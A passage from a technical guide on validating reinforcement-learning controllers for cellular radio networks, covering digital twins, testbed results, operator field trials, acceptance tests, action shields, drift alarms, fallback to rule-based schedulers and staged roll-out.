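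After the tests, the developers may sensibly want to train a final controller on all the conditions, including those they withheld, because wider training should help in service. But this controller has different weights from the ones they tested, and its training data includes the networks they had held out. It therefore needs its own test on networks that none of the controllers have trained on.

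## Moving from the simulator to a working network

Held-out networks usually come from the same simulator as the training networks, so they share its errors. If the simulator delivers every channel report on time, a controller can pass every held-out test and still fail at the first site where reports arrive late. The sim-to-real gap is the performance a controller loses when it moves from a simulator to physical radios:

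sim-to-real gap = score in the simulator − score on the real network

*How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap between simulation and reality to simplified models and to site properties that nobody knows exactly, such as how strongly a particular wall reflects radio waves.

As with the generalisation gap, a large gap between simulated and real performance can arise just because the real site is harder than the simulated one. To measure how much the controller's decisions lower its score, a tester would need the score of the best possible controller for that site.

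Nobody can directly measure the best score a controller could achieve on a given network. In a simulator, a tester can approximate it by training a matched controller on the test network. On a live network, that training would expose customers to random actions for as long as it lasted, and the network would change in the meantime. A tester also cannot replay a time slot on a live network to see what would have happened if the access point had served a different user. Field tests therefore compare the controller with something the operator can run, usually the existing rule at other times or in other cells. These comparisons show whether the controller improves on the rule, but not how far it falls short of the best achievable score.

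### A ladder of tests

An operator can approach the live network in steps, replacing more of the simulation with real equipment, real data and finally real users.

| Test | What is real | Failures it can show | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Nothing | Bad decisions in any modelled condition, including rare and dangerous ones | Anything the model leaves out |
| Digital twin (a simulator calibrated to one site) | The site's map and channel measurements | Bad decisions caused by this site's layout | Errors in the map, the traffic model or the timing |
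| Radio testbed | Radios, phones and network software | Late or missing reports, slow computation, trouble during handovers | Effects of many cells and thousands of users |
| Shadow running (decisions are logged but not executed) | All inputs, at full scale | Unfamiliar inputs, invalid choices, missed deadlines | The consequences of the decisions |
| Limited live trial | Everything, at a few sites | Harm to actual users and neighbouring cells | Rare failures and conditions at other sites |

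Later tests do not replace earlier ones, because a simulator can reproduce a stadium crowd a thousand times in a night, whereas a month-long live trial may not include one.

Some failures also involve more than one controller. O-RAN (Open Radio Access Network) is an architecture whose open interfaces let third-party control software run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn that independently developed programs in O-RAN may act on the same network resources and conflict. For example, one program could move users to a cell while another lowers that cell's power. Even realistic tests of each program alone would miss this.

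### Calibrating a digital twin

The radio part of a digital twin is often a ray tracer. It follows the signal's paths over a three-dimensional map of the site and calculates how surfaces reflect, bend and weaken the signal. The map gives the position of each wall but rarely its electrical properties. To estimate them, the operator sets up a few test transmitters and receivers, measures the channels H, and searches for the material parameters ρ that minimise

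average mismatch between the measured H and the simulated Ĥ(ρ)

Ruah and colleagues describe ray tracers that can calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the simulated channel. The search can then adjust all the parameters together in the direction that reduces the mismatch, much as training adjusts the weights of a neural network.

If a wall is in the wrong place on the map, changing its material will not fix the error. A wall that is 2 centimetres out of place can change the length of a reflected path by up to 4 centimetres, almost half the 8.6-centimetre wavelength at 3.5 GHz. Two equally strong paths that reinforce each other at the real site may then nearly cancel in the twin. A calibration that ignores position errors could wrongly change the wall's reflectivity to compensate.

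Ruah and colleagues' remedy alternates between estimating the phase error of each path from the current material parameters and updating those parameters using the estimates. They compared it with simpler methods in a street canyon where the direct path was blocked, two reflected paths remained, and one wall was misplaced in the twin. A calibration that ignored phase errors predicted received power poorly at every measurement bandwidth. Treating the phases as completely random worked better as the bandwidth became wide enough to separate the two paths by arrival time, which takes about 30 MHz if their lengths differ by 10 metres. Estimating the phase errors greatly reduced the prediction error, even at narrower bandwidths.

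This result concerns received power, so it does not show how much a controller would gain from training in the better twin. A tester can at least check the twin against the real network at positions the calibration did not use, and compare queues, handovers and report delays as well as the channel.

### Training for the error that remains

A calibrated twin still contains errors, and Ruah and colleagues describe two kinds of training that allow for them. One is Bayesian training, which uses many versions of the twin, each with a probability based on prior knowledge and how well it fits the measurements. The controller trains on versions drawn according to these probabilities. This resembles domain randomisation, except that measurements from the site help determine how often each version appears.

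Suppose the measurements leave three possible interference levels in the earlier two-transmitter example: 2 with a probability of 40%, and 30 and 50 with a probability of 30% each. A controller trained only on the most probable level learns to transmit together, because that gives a total of 10.2 at that level. But averaged over all three levels, transmitting together gives 6.3 and taking turns gives 6.7. If its inputs do not indicate the interference level, a controller trained on all three levels learns to take turns.

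Ruah and colleagues illustrate the method with four devices that use multi-agent reinforcement learning to share a channel to one base station. The twin has to estimate how likely packets are to get through when several devices transmit at once. Training on several plausible channels gave better results than training on the single most probable one, especially when calibration data was scarce. The test was simulated and the uncertainty concerned the level of interference, so it does not show how the method copes with a kind of error that is missing from every version of the twin.

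Prediction-powered inference instead corrects the loss, the measure of error that training minimises:

corrected loss = loss on twin data + (loss on real samples − loss on the twin's version of those samples)

If the loss is 0.20 on data from the digital twin, 0.35 on a hundred real samples and 0.22 on the twin's version of those samples, the corrected loss is 0.20 + (0.35 − 0.22) = 0.33. Most of the training data still comes from the twin, and the real samples show how much its errors distort the result.

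Ruah and colleagues report results for selecting a radio beam from a user's location, a task that does not involve reinforcement learning. Treating the twin's data as real gave no clear benefit over training only on the few real samples. The correction helped somewhat, and a version that uses every real sample for both calibration and correction did much better.

A single correction for the whole site can do harm if the twin's errors vary from place to place. In an outdoor example, the twin predicted the best beam directions badly where buildings blocked the line of sight. With a single correction, the trained model did worse in those places than a model trained only on real samples. Separate corrections for users with and without a line of sight gave lower errors throughout. The "real" channels in this example also came from ray tracing, so the test compared one simulation with another.

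A tester can use the same idea to estimate a controller's real score. The tester averages the scores from many twin runs, then adds the average difference between real and twin scores in a few paired runs. If real scores have a standard deviation of 20%, the average of 25 real runs has a standard error of 4%. If the differences between real and twin scores have a standard deviation of 5%, the corrected estimate from 25 paired runs has a standard error of about 1%. The paired runs must cover all the important conditions, because the correction cannot account for errors in conditions they leave out.

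### Adding a cell to a testbed

A network can also change after a controller has started to work well on it. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed testbed evidence on this problem in *RANPILOT*, a paper for the networking conference SIGCOMM. They built a 5G network from open-source software, two software-defined radios and commercial smartphones. They made planned changes to it, such as adding a cell, and measured how models trained before each change performed afterwards.

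Two of the three models do not control the network. One predicts a phone's throughput over the next two seconds so that a video application can choose its picture quality. The other looks for anomalies in the network's measurements.

To measure how much adding a cell changed the data, Yu and colleagues compared each new sample x with every training sample t:

similarity of x = highest value, over all t, of (x · t) / (|x| |t|)

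The similarity of a set of measurements x to the training data is its maximum cosine similarity with any training sample. It is 1 if the measurements in x have the same proportions as those in some training sample. Traffic was recorded in two-second intervals for 20 minutes before and 20 minutes after the change. After the change, most traffic still resembled the training data, but the similarity was below 0.7 in about 48 of the 600 intervals (8%).

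The throughput predictor's errors were concentrated in this 8% of intervals, where they rose above 10 Mbit/s. Most failures coincided with updates to radio control policies, which can cause events such as handovers to a new cell. An average can make such failures look minor. If the error were 10 Mbit/s in 8% of intervals and 1 Mbit/s in the rest, the average would be about 1.7 Mbit/s.

Cosine similarity also stays the same if every measurement in a sample doubles, because the proportions do not change. A tester concerned about heavy traffic should therefore compare the sizes of the measurements too.

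### Downtime and recovery

Yu and colleagues define AI downtime as the time from the network change until the adapted model reaches 95% of its best performance. With continued learning on new data, the predictor took 29 minutes and the anomaly detector took 20. Training new models from scratch took 31 and 21 minutes, so reusing the old models saved at most two minutes. Collecting enough useful data took 25 of the predictor's 29 minutes, so a faster computer would have saved little time.

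Downtime measures how long a problem lasts but not how severe it is. When two radio units shared a scheduling unit, the old anomaly detector found none of the resulting anomalies. With two separate cells, it found 86.5% of the anomalies, but more than half of its alarms were false because it classified ordinary interference between the cells as malicious. An operator using such a detector to monitor a learned scheduler could lose that protection just after a network change, when the scheduler is also likely to perform poorly.

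The threshold also needs care. One anomaly detector that Yu and colleagues prepared in advance started with an accuracy of 97.5%, compared with 99.8% for the best version. Its accuracy and its two other scores were already above 95% of the best performance, yet its listed downtime is 2.4 minutes, so that figure must depend on a stricter threshold or another measure.

### Preparing on synthetic data

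RANPilot, the system that Yu and colleagues developed, prepares a model before a planned change in four steps:

1. It takes ten minutes of measurements from the current network.
2. An emulator combines them with software versions of the planned cells and control rules, and produces ten minutes of synthetic measurements.
3. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, extends these to an hour with varied continuations.
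4. The model trains on the synthetic data before the operator changes the network.

After the change, the model continues to learn from real measurements, with priority for those that differ most from normal traffic.

The emulator uses a simple channel model instead of ray tracing and puts more detail into scheduling, handovers and congestion between parts of the base station. Yu and colleagues compared it with a ray-tracing twin, which followed the general trend of the real throughput but missed the sharp fluctuations. An accurate radio model may therefore still leave out the events that cause a controller to fail. For the throughput predictor, adding random noise to old recordings instead of emulating the change worked almost as badly as no preparation.

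Anyone who wants to prepare a power controller this way should look closely at the channel model. In decibels, it is

SINR = transmit power − path loss + shadowing + fading − noise

The formula has no term for interference from other cells. Yu and colleagues write that the emulator adjusts the traffic of new cells to reflect interference. But a power controller needs an emulator in which raising one cell's power lowers the rates in neighbouring cells by the right amount, and their experiments do not test whether this one does.

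### Results for the learned resource allocator

The third model is a reinforcement-learning agent that assigns phones to cells and divides the spectrum among them. Yu and colleagues first trained it to maximise throughput for file transfers, then added a cell to the network. After the agent had adapted, they replaced the file transfers with augmented-reality video. For the video, they added each phone's buffer level to the agent's inputs and a penalty for low buffers to its reward.

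| Method | Downtime after adding a cell | Downtime after the change to video |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent, continued learning on real data | 26 min | 21 min |
| Preparation with emulated data | 12 min | 15 min |
| The same, with the data extended by the transformer | 8 min | 9 min |
| The same, with prioritised learning after the change | 4 min | 3 min |

Using emulated data alone cut downtime by 14 minutes, more than half, when the network gained a cell, but by only 6 minutes after the change to video. The cell addition is the better guide to train-test mismatch because the agent's objective stayed the same, whereas the change to video gave the agent a new task, with new inputs and a new reward.

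Even the prepared agent kept learning on the network for several minutes, so these are not results for a frozen controller. Yu and colleagues report that preparation gave high throughput immediately after the cell was added, which suggests that a frozen copy might have done well. The frozen-copy test described earlier for KISS would check this.

Because the ideal is unavailable, the comparison uses a matched controller, which is the same kind of agent at the best performance it reached after adapting. The comparison includes no conventional scheduler, so the 26 minutes do not show whether a simple rule would have served users better during that time, or even after the agent had recovered.

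RANPilot also depends on knowing the change in advance and on having recordings that represent the site. When Yu and colleagues moved the whole system to a site without earlier recordings, the synthetic data resembled the real data noticeably less. They do not claim that RANPilot handles unplanned changes, such as a sudden crowd or a new building that reflects signals. The method is meant for base stations with one to four cells and does not model beamforming in detail. The testbed had only two physical radio units, so it could show interference between neighbours but not the combined effect of many moderate interferers on a user at the edge of coverage.

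### Shadow running

In shadow running, the existing scheduler keeps control of the live network while the learned controller receives the same inputs and records what it would have done. Without any risk to users, the operator can use this log to count how often a measurement is missing, how often the controller selects a user who has already left, how often a decision arrives after the slot has begun, and how many inputs lie outside the training range.

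While the existing rule still runs the network, the outcomes of the controller's own decisions remain mostly unknown. In link adaptation, the log allows some conclusions. If the existing rule sent a packet at 3 bits/s/Hz and it arrived, a lower rate would almost certainly have worked too, but if the controller would have chosen 4, nobody knows whether the packet would have arrived. The outcome is even less certain for a power controller, because a different power would have changed the interference at every neighbour.

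The existing scheduler also determines which situations the shadow controller encounters. If the controller would leave one user waiting too long, the existing scheduler still serves that user and the queue empties, so the controller is never tested on the backlog its own choices would have created. Good results in the shadow log therefore cannot rule out the unstable queues described earlier.

Looking only at periods in which both schedulers made the same decisions does not solve this. If they agree in 90% of slots, independently from slot to slot, they agree on every slot in only about one of every 38,000 stretches of 100 slots. These stretches are also likely to be the easy ones. To see the effects of the controller's own decisions, the operator can feed the recorded traffic into a calibrated twin or let the controller run a small part of the network.

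### Live trials in 2025 and 2026

By September 2026, Ericsson had about 15 customers in live deployments or trials of AI in the radio network (Tomás, 2026, *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*). The best-documented trials are of a product called the AI-native Scheduler for Link Adaptation. The published descriptions are about choosing the transmission rate, the task that Demirel and colleagues studied in simulation. Despite the word "Scheduler" in the product's name, they do not describe a controller that selects users, nor one that sets the power of access points.

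The Australian trial with the operator Optus has the clearest link to reinforcement learning, which Ericsson (2026) describes as the trial's "core technology". For the trial with T-Mobile in the United States, Ericsson (2026) mentions a neural network that predicts radio conditions, but not reinforcement learning. For the Japanese trial, SoftBank (2026) likewise describes a predictive model, in this case for channel capacity. Ericsson trained that model on data from the actual network, so the trial may be closer to a matched test than to a test on an unfamiliar network.

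Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson* says the T-Mobile trials began early in the second quarter of 2025 and names four of the markets. Telecompetitor's *Ericsson Holds Successful Test of AI-Native Link Adaptation* covers a field test with Bell Canada and notes that the companies gave no details of how they tested. BT moved from a trial to commercial use across its EE network in London, according to Technuter's *BT and Ericsson upgrade London network with AI software deployment* (2026).

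The AT&T test may not have involved customers. Converge Digest's *AT&T, Ericsson Demo AI-Driven Link Adaptation on Intel Xeon 6* describes it as a demonstration that used AT&T's frequency bands and propagation characteristics. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AT&T and Ericsson boost Cloud RAN performance with AI-native software* calls the software a "learning algorithm", which could mean many methods besides reinforcement learning.

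All the gains in the table are the companies' own figures, and all concern downloads.

| Operator | Extent and duration | Reinforcement learning | Comparison | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Canada, 2025 | Field test, no details | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 20% in throughput, up to 10% in spectral efficiency |
| T-Mobile, 2025–26 | Several US markets, about a year before the results | Not stated | Older rule-based methods | Up to 15% in throughput, nearly 10% in spectral efficiency |
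| Optus, March 2026 | One site, duration not stated | Yes | Apparently the usual fixed rules | Over 20% in cell throughput, in medium to poor radio conditions |
| SoftBank, August 2026 | Several locations, number and duration not stated | Not stated | Conventional technology | About 10% on average in throughput and in spectral efficiency |
| BT, September–November 2026 | Trial in north London, then all of EE's London network | Not stated | Previous link adaptation | 26% on average in throughput, over 13% in spectral efficiency |
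| AT&T | Demonstration | Not stated | Rule-based link adaptation | Up to 20% in throughput |

Several other operators have reported trials. *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial* (Telecompaper) describes a test of the same Ericsson product on Orange's live network in Madrid in July 2026. *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test* (Tomás, 2026) says that AT&T and Verizon reported in October that AI-based features had improved throughput, spectral efficiency and coverage. Nokia's partners include Elisa and Deutsche Telekom, for which *Elisa and Deutsche Telekom Partner with Nokia and NVIDIA on AI-RAN* (Baburajan, 2026) reports a 15% faster uplink (phone to network). *O2 UK trial Nokia's AI-powered radio access network* (Jackson, 2026) reports that O2 has also completed a live deployment of Nokia's technology in Britain. Each announcement is evidence about reinforcement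 learning only if the operator or manufacturer confirms that the product uses it.

A trial with the Japanese operator KDDI comes closer to interference control. An Ericsson program adjusted the busiest cells to reduce uplink interference. Average uplink throughput rose by 9.6% in 4G and 3.1% in 5G, while uplink traffic grew by about 10%, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and KDDI Complete AI-Driven Uplink Optimization Trial*. Choosing the busiest cells can exaggerate a gain, because some are only temporarily busy and would have improved anyway. Growth in traffic has the opposite effect, making the gain look smaller. Comparing these cells with equally busy ones that didn't use the program would have accounted for both effects.

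### Reading a reported gain

BT's figures of 26% and 13% can both be right. In a simple model where all active downloads share a cell's capacity equally,

average download speed = capacity − load

With a capacity of 100 Mbit/s and a load of 50, the average speed is 50. If better link adaptation raises the capacity by 13%, the speed rises to 63, which is 26% more. BT has not published the load, so the exact match may be a coincidence. In the same model, the speed would rise by 16% at a load of 20 and by 65% at a load of 80. Throughput gains from networks with different loads are therefore hard to compare, and spectral efficiency is usually a better measure of the software's effect.

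The same model shows why comparing speeds before and after an upgrade can mislead. If the load falls from 50 to 45 between the two measurements, speeds rise by 10% without any new software. The Optus, T-Mobile and SoftBank announcements do not state whether the old rule ran before the trial, on alternate days or in other cells at the same time. Switching between the old and new software at random times would give both the same mixture of busy and quiet periods.

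Comparing neighbouring cells can also be misleading if the controller changes interference. Suppose a new power controller raises one cell's throughput from 100 to 110 and lowers that of two neighbours from 100 to 95 each. The first cell then appears 16% better than its neighbours, although the total throughput of the three cells has not changed. A trial of scheduling or power control should therefore switch groups of adjacent cells together and include the surrounding cells in the result. Link adaptation affects neighbours less, so the published trials offer little experience with this problem.

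An average gain can also include cells that got worse. SoftBank reported an average gain of about 10% across its locations and a maximum of about 50%. If there were ten locations, one could have gained 50% and another lost 20% while the other eight gained about 8.8% on average. SoftBank says it evaluated robustness and stability, but gives figures only for throughput and spectral efficiency.

GeekRadar's *EE says London's 5G downloads got 26% faster* (2026) also notes that EE published no breakdown for the slowest connections. Optus concentrated on medium to poor radio conditions, where a weak controller could do the most harm, but its figure is for a whole cell, so some of that cell's users could have received less than before.

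T-Mobile's results come from a wider area, and the companies say these results match earlier tests in fewer places. This is encouraging evidence that the average gain carries over to new sites. To check the worst cells, an operator would need the change in 5th-percentile rate, failed calls and delay for every cell. *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026) reports that SK Telecom sees scaling such features across several manufacturers' networks as a challenge, so different equipment would need separate tests.

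A trial at too few sites can miss a failure, however carefully it is measured. If a controller fails at 5% of sites, a trial at one randomly chosen site has a 95% chance of missing the problem. With 20 sites the chance is still 36%, and it falls below 5% only with 59 or more. These figures assume that the failure would occur during the trial at every affected site. If it occurs only in a snowstorm or during a football match, the trial also has to run long enough to include one.

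## Deciding whether a controller is safe to switch on, and when to switch it off

After the simulations and trials, the operator has to decide whether the results are good enough. In an acceptance test, the operator makes that decision using rules fixed before seeing any results: which conditions to cover, how poor the service may get, and how many failures lead to rejection. A controller that passes can still fail in service, so the operator also needs safeguards that limit the damage and a tested way to return to the old scheduler.

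### An acceptance test with a floor in every condition

Suppose an operator wants to replace its proportional-fair scheduler. It first freezes everything that affects the controller's decisions, including the weights, the input scaling and any limits on actions. It then writes down four rules (the numbers are invented):

1. The test covers 16 combinations of four densities and four traffic loads. Further conditions add late or missing measurements, faster users, sudden surges in traffic and the loss of a neighbouring access point.
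2. In every condition, the 5th-percentile rate must be at least 1 Mbit/s and the 99th-percentile delay at most 100 milliseconds.
3. The existing scheduler runs on the same layouts. The controller's 5th-percentile rate may not be more than 5% below the existing scheduler's in any condition.
4. The developers choose between versions of the controller on one set of layouts. The operator judges the chosen version on another set, and only once.

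The table shows possible results for four of the conditions.

| Condition | 5th-percentile rate, existing scheduler | 5th-percentile rate, controller | 99th-percentile delay, existing scheduler | 99th-percentile delay, controller | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, light traffic | 4.0 Mbit/s | 5.0 Mbit/s | 20 ms | 18 ms | Pass |
| Sparse, heavy traffic | 2.0 Mbit/s | 2.4 Mbit/s | 60 ms | 50 ms | Pass |
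| Dense, light traffic | 3.0 Mbit/s | 3.6 Mbit/s | 25 ms | 22 ms | Pass |
| Dense, heavy traffic | 1.2 Mbit/s | 0.8 Mbit/s | 80 ms | 140 ms | Fail |

Averaged over the four conditions, the controller's 5th-percentile rate is 2.95 Mbit/s, 16% higher than the existing scheduler's 2.55, and its delay is 57.5 milliseconds, well within the limit. But in dense networks with heavy traffic, it misses both the rate and delay limits, and its rate falls a third below the existing scheduler's. The operator can reject the controller or, if the network can detect when a cell becomes dense and busy, keep the existing scheduler for those cells.

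The controller should have to pass both the fixed floor and the comparison with the existing scheduler. The comparison alone would let it give poor service wherever the existing scheduler already does, and a controller held only to the floor could cut a 5th-percentile rate from 4 Mbit/s to 1.1 and still pass. If a layout is so overloaded that neither scheduler can reach the floor, the operator can require only that the controller do no worse than the existing scheduler, but should still report the layout.

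The true rate could be below the 1 Mbit/s floor even if the measured rate is 1.02 Mbit/s. To estimate the uncertainty, the operator can draw whole layouts at random from the test results, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the percentile for each of several thousand such draws. The controller meets the condition if at least 95% of these values reach the floor. Drawing individual users instead would understate the uncertainty, because users in the same layout share the same interference.

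A percentile for a whole condition can miss a layout in which one user receives nothing, so the operator also counts failed layouts. In this example, a layout fails if, under the controller but not under the existing scheduler, any user's rate stays below 0.1 Mbit/s or any queue keeps growing.

### What a test without failures establishes

If a controller fails in a share p of all possible layouts, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent layouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

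p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Layouts tested | Failures seen | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Equivalent in a network of 50,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 2,900 cells |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | 150 cells |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.47% | About 240 cells |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.63% | About 310 cells |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 50 cells |

If each layout represents a random cell at a random moment, a failure rate of 0.3% means about 150 cells are failing at any time. The same cells may fail every day if the cause is a fixed feature such as a wall, but the failures move around the network if the cause is where users happen to stand.

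A rule that allows no failures will also reject many good controllers. A controller that fails in 0.05% of layouts has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 1,000. Testing 2,100 layouts and allowing two failures gives the same 0.3% upper limit, and the same controller would pass 91% of the time. The operator has to choose the number of layouts and how many failures to allow in advance, because adding layouts after a failure would invalidate the calculation.

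A test without failures sets a looser limit on the failure rate in each condition than on the overall rate, because each condition gets only some of the layouts. If 1,000 layouts are split evenly across 16 conditions, each condition gets about 62, and its failure rate could still be nearly 5%. Showing that the rate is at most 0.3% in every condition takes about 1,000 layouts per condition, or 16,000 in total. The operator doesn't need to correct for running 16 tests, because the controller has to pass them all. If its failure rate exceeds 0.3% in any condition, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 16.

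The layouts also have to be independent. If failures depend on the positions of walls and access points, simulating ten layouts with 100 random seeds each gives only ten independent samples, not 1,000, and the upper limit is 26%.

Choosing a controller and judging it on the same layouts can make it look safer than it is. Suppose developers test ten versions on the same 1,000 layouts, and each has a true failure rate of 0.3%. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will show none. If the developers pick that version, its clean result is mostly luck. If a controller fails and they retrain it, the judging layouts have influenced development, so the next version needs to be judged on new ones.

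### Why the limit holds only for the networks sampled

The calculation assumes that layouts occur in the test in the same proportions as in the real network. Suppose a controller fails in 20% of layouts that are both dense and busy, and never in any others. If the simulator draws such layouts 1% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.2%, and the controller has a 14% chance of passing 1,000 layouts without a failure. If 10% of the operator's cells are dense and busy, the real failure rate is 2%, or 1,000 cells out of 50,000, which is more than six times the limit the operator calculated.

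Adding more layouts from the same simulator would only give a more precise figure for the wrong mixture of networks. Separate results for each condition are more useful, because the operator can weight them by how often each condition occurs in its own network. If the test leaves out a condition, though, the operator has no result to weight. Wigmore, in *Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Network Control*, describes poor performance in unseen network topologies and traffic as a common problem for learned queue controllers.

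Formal verification proves, without sampling, that a controller has a certain property for every input in a defined region. In their survey of reinforcement learning for radio access networks, Lu and colleagues find that it is less developed for neural networks in O-RAN than for simplified models. Metere and colleagues, for example, verified thresholds for energy saving and service availability in a program that switches cells on and off, but they checked a model of the program's behaviour rather than trained weights. Exact proofs need a lot of computation when a neural network is large and has many inputs, so for now they are likely to suit the simple rules around a controller better than the controller itself.

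### Limits on actions

An action limit, or shield, checks the controller's decisions before they reach the radio and replaces any that break a rule. The simplest limits cap the transmit power or exclude users who have no data waiting.

A scheduler also needs a limit on waiting time. Suppose it serves one user per one-millisecond slot, and the shield takes over to serve any user whose data have waited 50 milliseconds. With 20 users, the shield takes at most 20 of every 50 slots and leaves the controller at least 30. With 60 users, no scheduler can serve everyone within 50 milliseconds, so the guarantee fails when the cell is most crowded. The operator has to specify what happens then, for example by limiting the number of users or giving emergency calls priority.

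*SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) applies action limits to network slicing, which divides a network's capacity between services with different requirements. Lu and colleagues explain that a learned model predicts the cost of an action, and the system projects the action onto a safe set, which means choosing the nearest permitted action. If the controller proposes shares of 70%, 20% and 10% for three services, but the third needs at least 15%, the nearest permitted shares are 67.5%, 17.5% and 15%.

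This protection is only as good as the rule that defines "safe". If a service suddenly needs 25%, a minimum of 15% is not enough. In *SafeSlice*, the cost model is learned, so unfamiliar conditions could cause errors in both the controller and its shield. Training with constraints is no substitute for a shield. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that such methods typically keep within their limits on average, and most reliably near the end of training. One caller could still have a very long delay while the average stays within its limit.

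A limit applied separately at each access point also can't prevent harm from a combination of permitted actions. In the earlier border example, each access point is allowed to transmit at full power, but when both do, their total rate is 3.1 bits/s/Hz instead of 6.7. Preventing this requires a rule that covers both access points together.

The acceptance test should run with the shield switched on, because the shield is part of the controller that goes into service. The tester should also record how often the shield intervenes. If it overrides 30% of decisions in one condition and 1% elsewhere, the controller is probably unsuited to that condition, even if it passes the test.

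### Alarms when conditions change

A drift alarm compares current measurements with those from training. Its usefulness depends on how quickly it detects a change and how often it gives a false alarm.

A controller like Nasir and Guo's has 57 inputs. If an alarm flags any input outside the range of 99.9% of its training values, and the inputs are independent, the alarm will go off in 5.5% of slots under normal conditions. With 20-millisecond slots, that is almost three false alarms per second.

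The operator could instead trigger the alarm only when more than 20% of slots in the last ten minutes were flagged. If a change in the network raises the true share from 5.5% to 40%, the ten-minute average takes about 4.2 minutes to reach 20%. In the earlier queue example, where arrivals exceeded service by two packets per second, about 500 packets would be waiting by then, and each new one would wait more than five seconds. A shorter window would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. To measure this trade-off, a tester can insert known changes into recorded measurements and report the detection delay and the number of false alarms per month.

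Some harmful changes never trigger an input alarm:

- Delayed measurements can have normal values and still describe a channel that no longer exists.
- Every input can be within its own range while their combination is new.
- Rescaling with locally measured percentiles, as in the design of Naderializadeh and colleagues, can hide a change, so the alarm should check the raw measurements.
- An attacker can send false measurements that look plausible. Lu and colleagues describe attacks in which compromised users falsified signal-power reports or a malicious cell sent false data to a traffic-steering program.

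A learned alarm can also be a victim of the change it should detect, like the anomaly detector that failed in the *RANPILOT* testbed.

The operator therefore also needs alarms on the service users receive, such as delay and the 5th-percentile rate. These detect failures whatever the cause, but only after users are affected. An alarm on total traffic could have missed the Optus outage described earlier, in which a mishandled upgrade stopped most emergency calls while ordinary voice calls still connected. Emergency calls are too rare in any one cell to give a prompt warning, so regular test calls would be a better check.

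There is little evidence on how well the whole process, from detecting drift to validating a new controller, works in O-RAN. Lu and colleagues found that existing studies of reinforcement learning do not demonstrate this process from start to finish, and do not compare scheduled retraining with retraining after an alarm.

### Returning to a rule-based scheduler

When an alarm goes off, the operator can switch back to the old scheduler, whose behaviour is familiar. But switching also changes the interference that neighbouring access points receive.

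Suppose the two access points in the border example always have data and take turns, so each user receives 3.33 bits/s/Hz on average. Access point A then returns to a rule that always transmits at full power, while B keeps transmitting in every other slot. A's user receives 4.1 and B's receives 0.8, a drop of 76% for B's user, although B's controller has not changed. B's measurements show strong interference, which may trigger B's alarm. If B also returns to full power, each user receives 1.57, less than half the original rate. A false alarm at one access point could spread this way through a whole neighbourhood.

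Switching neighbouring access points together avoids the mixed state. A fixed schedule of turns would keep both users at 3.33, but it would be the wrong rule for the layout with a wall. The fallback rule therefore needs its own acceptance tests, including ones in which only some access points switch.

Switching back to the old scheduler also requires preparation. A proportional-fair scheduler uses each user's past average rate, so those averages have to stay up to date while the learned controller is in charge. The old scheduler must also clear any backlog present at the switch. If 500 packets are waiting, 97 arrive per second and the old scheduler can serve 100 per second, clearing the backlog takes almost three minutes. A test that starts the old scheduler with empty queues would not show this delay.

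Switching back to the learned controller too early can start a cycle in which the old scheduler improves the service, the alarm stops, the learned controller takes over again and the failure returns. A minimum waiting period reduces the number of switches, but the operator should find the cause of the failure before switching back.

Where the switch runs limits how quickly it can turn the controller off. In O-RAN, control programs called xApps typically act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. With one-millisecond slots, even a fast xApp's instruction would arrive ten or more slots after the problem. A scheduler that decides in every slot therefore needs its action limits, and preferably its switch to the old rule, inside the base station.

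Other O-RAN control programs may also react in ways that conflict with the fallback. Lu and colleagues describe a remedy from Giannopoulos and colleagues that tests conflicting power settings in a digital twin before applying them to the live network. Soldati and colleagues warn that controllers learning simultaneously from the same cells can make each other's training unstable. Freezing the controllers removes that problem, but their decisions can still conflict, so the operator should test the fallback with the other programs running.

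### Staged roll-out

A staged roll-out limits how many users are affected by a failure that testing missed. Suppose the controller would fail in 1% of cells, independently of one another. A first stage of 60 cells has only a 45% chance of including at least one such cell. A second stage of 600 cells has a 99.8% chance, and an average of six would fail. Switching the controller on in all 50,000 cells at once would cause about 500 failures.

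The calculation is too optimistic if failures cluster. Testing scheduling or power control requires groups of adjacent cells, and 60 groups of ten cells may provide little more information than 60 independent cells. The operator should spread the groups across different terrain, traffic and equipment. Each stage must also include at least one weekly peak.

An operator can also limit the early stages to certain conditions. Lu and colleagues describe work by Gassert and Althoff in which the existing controller stays in control while the learned one gradually takes over selected states. Given the results in the acceptance table, an operator could start the learned controller in sparse areas and keep the old scheduler in dense ones.

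Before each stage, the operator should decide which results would stop it. Lu and colleagues found no common O-RAN rules for promoting a controller from one stage to the next, and no common interface for rolling it back. They cite proposals to store matching versions of the data, simulator settings, model and code, so that engineers can reconstruct what was running. If a controller's input scaling is measured locally, the stored version must include the scaling table, because restoring old weights with a new table would create an untested combination.

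### Robustness results for O-RAN control software

Several O-RAN studies report robust controllers, but they often define robustness as something weaker than a minimum level of service for every user. *RSLAQ* (Yungaicela-Naula, Sharma and Scott-Hayward, 2025) presents an xApp that divides radio resources among three kinds of service. Its reward includes each service's targets, because a controller that only maximises total performance may give one service more than it needs while another falls short.

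In simulations, the xApp kept reliability above 95% in challenging scenarios. Yungaicela-Naula and colleagues define reliability as the percentage of times that the service requirements are met. At exactly 95%, the network could miss its targets for 72 minutes a day, which may be tolerable for file downloads but not for emergency calls. The researchers also treat the maximum number of users per service as critical, because too many users can make a target unreachable. An acceptance test should state that maximum, and the live network should enforce it.

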